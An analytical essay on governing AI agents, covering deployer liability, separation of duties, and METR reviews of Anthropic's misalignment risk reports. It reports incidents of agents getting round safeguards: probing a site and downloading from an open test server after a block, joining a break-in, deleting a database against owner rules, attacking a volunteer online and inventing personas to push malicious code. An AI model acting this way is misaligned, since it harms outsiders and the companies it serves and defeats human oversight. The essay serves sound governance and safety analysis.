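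An agent blocked from one route may try another, which criminologists call displacement. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe an agent that tried to download a public dataset from an Australian health agency. After a security service blocked the download, the agent probed the site for a weakness and then fetched the same file from a server meant for testing. The file was public, so this did little harm, but the agency had left the test server open.

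Lemieux and Abouzeid could include only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, and they had no comparison group of agents that behaved well, so their results cannot show how common deviation is or prove that missing guardians cause it. The results are more useful as a guide to where a company could intervene.

The argument from consequences can also be overstated. Penalties do not reliably deter people either, since lawyers kept filing invented citations after courts began imposing fines. Some of OpenAI's agents declined to join the break-in even though no agent faced a penalty, and one wrote that it was "clearly unethical". Training can evidently produce some restraint without the threat of a penalty, but it did not produce enough here, because other agents carried on.

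DeBardeleben would replace the missing deterrent by ensuring that whatever proposes an action is not its only reviewer. In an accounts department, one agent might work through the backlog while a reviewer with different information looks for entries that conceal a problem. A fixed program would hold sensitive payments for approval, and an auditor would look for patterns over several months. DeBardeleben concedes that these are ordinary engineering controls. The disagreement with Reid and colleagues is therefore fairly small and mostly about how much a company can still rely on signatures and penalties.

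### Making the deployer liable

The threat of a lawsuit cannot deter an agent, but it can deter the company that deploys it. Ayres and Balkin (2024) base a legal argument on this in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They begin with the problem that many laws make liability depend on intent. The law may treat a salesperson's knowing lie to a customer as fraud, but if an agent makes the same false statement and nobody at the company intended it, the company might escape liability.

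Ayres and Balkin would close this gap with objective standards, which judge conduct and risk without requiring proof of what anyone was thinking. These standards would apply to how people and companies design, train and use AI, including their decision to use it at all, and the agent would not be a responsible party.

Liability has a practical advantage because it leaves the choice of controls to the company, which usually knows more about its own work than a regulator does. The company can choose a narrower permission, an extra reviewer or no agent at all. Suppose a confirmation step costs $15,000 a year and reduces the annual chance of a $2 million loss from 3% to 1%. The expected saving is $40,000 a year, so a company that bears the whole loss should pay for the step. If customers bear $1.8 million of the loss, the company saves only $4,000 and has no financial reason to add the step unless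 it is liable for their losses.

Ayres and Balkin also discuss something like a safe harbour for copyright. A judge would ask whether the AI company had done enough to reduce the risk of infringement, so the parties would not have to argue in court about every output. A similar rule for agents would reward companies that prepare properly, but it could also reward those that buy impressive controls and never test them. Courts could ask for test results, such as the share of planted false invoices that reviewers caught.

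DeBardeleben thinks deployer liability is partly right but objects that it applies only after the failure. Deciding who pays does not by itself stop an agent from submitting a false entry. A company that expects to pay will probably spend more on prevention, which weakens the objection. Still, the objection is a fair warning that liability works only if managers turn it into controls before the agent acts.

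Another difficulty is finding somebody to sue. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan on how the law has treated nonhuman persons, from Roman associations to modern corporations. Such bodies always acted through human officeholders whom a court could question, prosecute or replace. An AI agent may act with no identifiable human responsible for it. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe an agent that published a post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code. The agent's operator was anonymous and came forward only later. Reid and colleagues' proposal for a named owner would help, at least for agents that companies run.

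Legal scholars also disagree about whether the agent's own conduct should matter. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. Courts could then attribute that conduct to people or firms without making the system a legal person. *Law-Following AI* considers the more direct approach of designing agents to obey human laws themselves, and notes that the law has always aimed its commands at human beings. Such a design could help with delegated misconduct, because a law-abiding agent would refuse a user who asked for a forged delivery note. It would help less in a case like PocketOS, where the agent broke its owner's rules but did not clearly break any law.

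The PocketOS case also gives little support to deployer liability. The company already had good reason to protect its database, and it still left a powerful token where the agent could find it. Making Railway share the loss might have done more, since Railway could have added a confirmation step for all its customers. The Hugging Face break-in supports deployer liability much more strongly, because the victim was an outsider. A company that expects to pay for such harm has more reason to monitor its tests, but liability would have changed the outcome only if it had led staff to act on the warnings that began in late May.

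Lemieux and Abouzeid give developers most of the responsibility for prevention and divide the rest among evaluation partners, operators and platforms. They stress that this division does not establish legal liability, and that a victim does not have a duty just because it could have prevented the harm. This division suits agents better than holding only the deployer responsible, because a small company like PocketOS can restrict a token but cannot retrain the model or redesign its host's systems.

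### Is deliberate deviation too rare to matter?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that it justifies much expense, because most mistakes by agents are probably ordinary errors and serious deviations seem very rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. It found no incidents of similar or worse severity beyond the four it already knew about, a rate of about one per 120 million transcripts.

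The figure is reassuring about serious break-ins, but it is weak evidence about offices. The search first looked for signs of internet access, so it would probably have missed an agent that quietly altered an invoice on a company's own system. In many of the transcripts, the agent may also have had no opportunity to break into anything. An earlier search covered roughly 141,000 hacking-test transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, or one in 47,000. When Anthropic recreated the situations, newer models acted harmfully in about 30% of runs and Mythos 5 in about 80%, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid.

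A deviation can be extremely rare overall and still be likely in certain situations. The UK government's AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs of a hacking test. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code, and the maintainer refused. The institute had allowed internet access and turned off some safeguards, so this 8% rate is much too high an estimate for ordinary work. A company would learn more by counting how often its own agents encounter blocked tasks and testing them on those.

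The sceptic also understates the problem by using the word "deliberate". Narrow permissions protect against bugs, hijacks and human error as well as overreach, so they can be worthwhile even if overreach alone would not justify them. Not every agent needs the same protection. DeBardeleben would put few controls on an assistant that only reads and summarises records, and many more on one that can change them.

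### Catastrophic risk and everyday failures

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Misalignment means pursuing aims the developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct as of July 2026, mainly because of the models' limited abilities and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

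METR's reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version of the report led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

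A low risk of catastrophe is compatible with frequent everyday failures. To cause a catastrophe, a misaligned model would probably have to complete a long series of difficult steps without anybody stopping it. If there were ten steps and the model had a 50% chance of completing each one, its chance of completing all ten would be about 0.1% (0.5^10). An accounting agent needs only one step to post a false entry, and PocketOS's agent deleted the database with a single request. Limited ability therefore protects well against catastrophe but very little against everyday failures.

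This protection also weakens as models improve. If the chance of getting through each step rose from 50% to 80%, the chance of completing all ten would rise from 0.1% to about 11%. These numbers are invented, and real steps would not be independent, but the example shows how a long plan could become feasible fairly suddenly.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives a reason to watch for such changes. The November review covered AI systems that speed up AI research, and METR had access to far more of Anthropic's private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.
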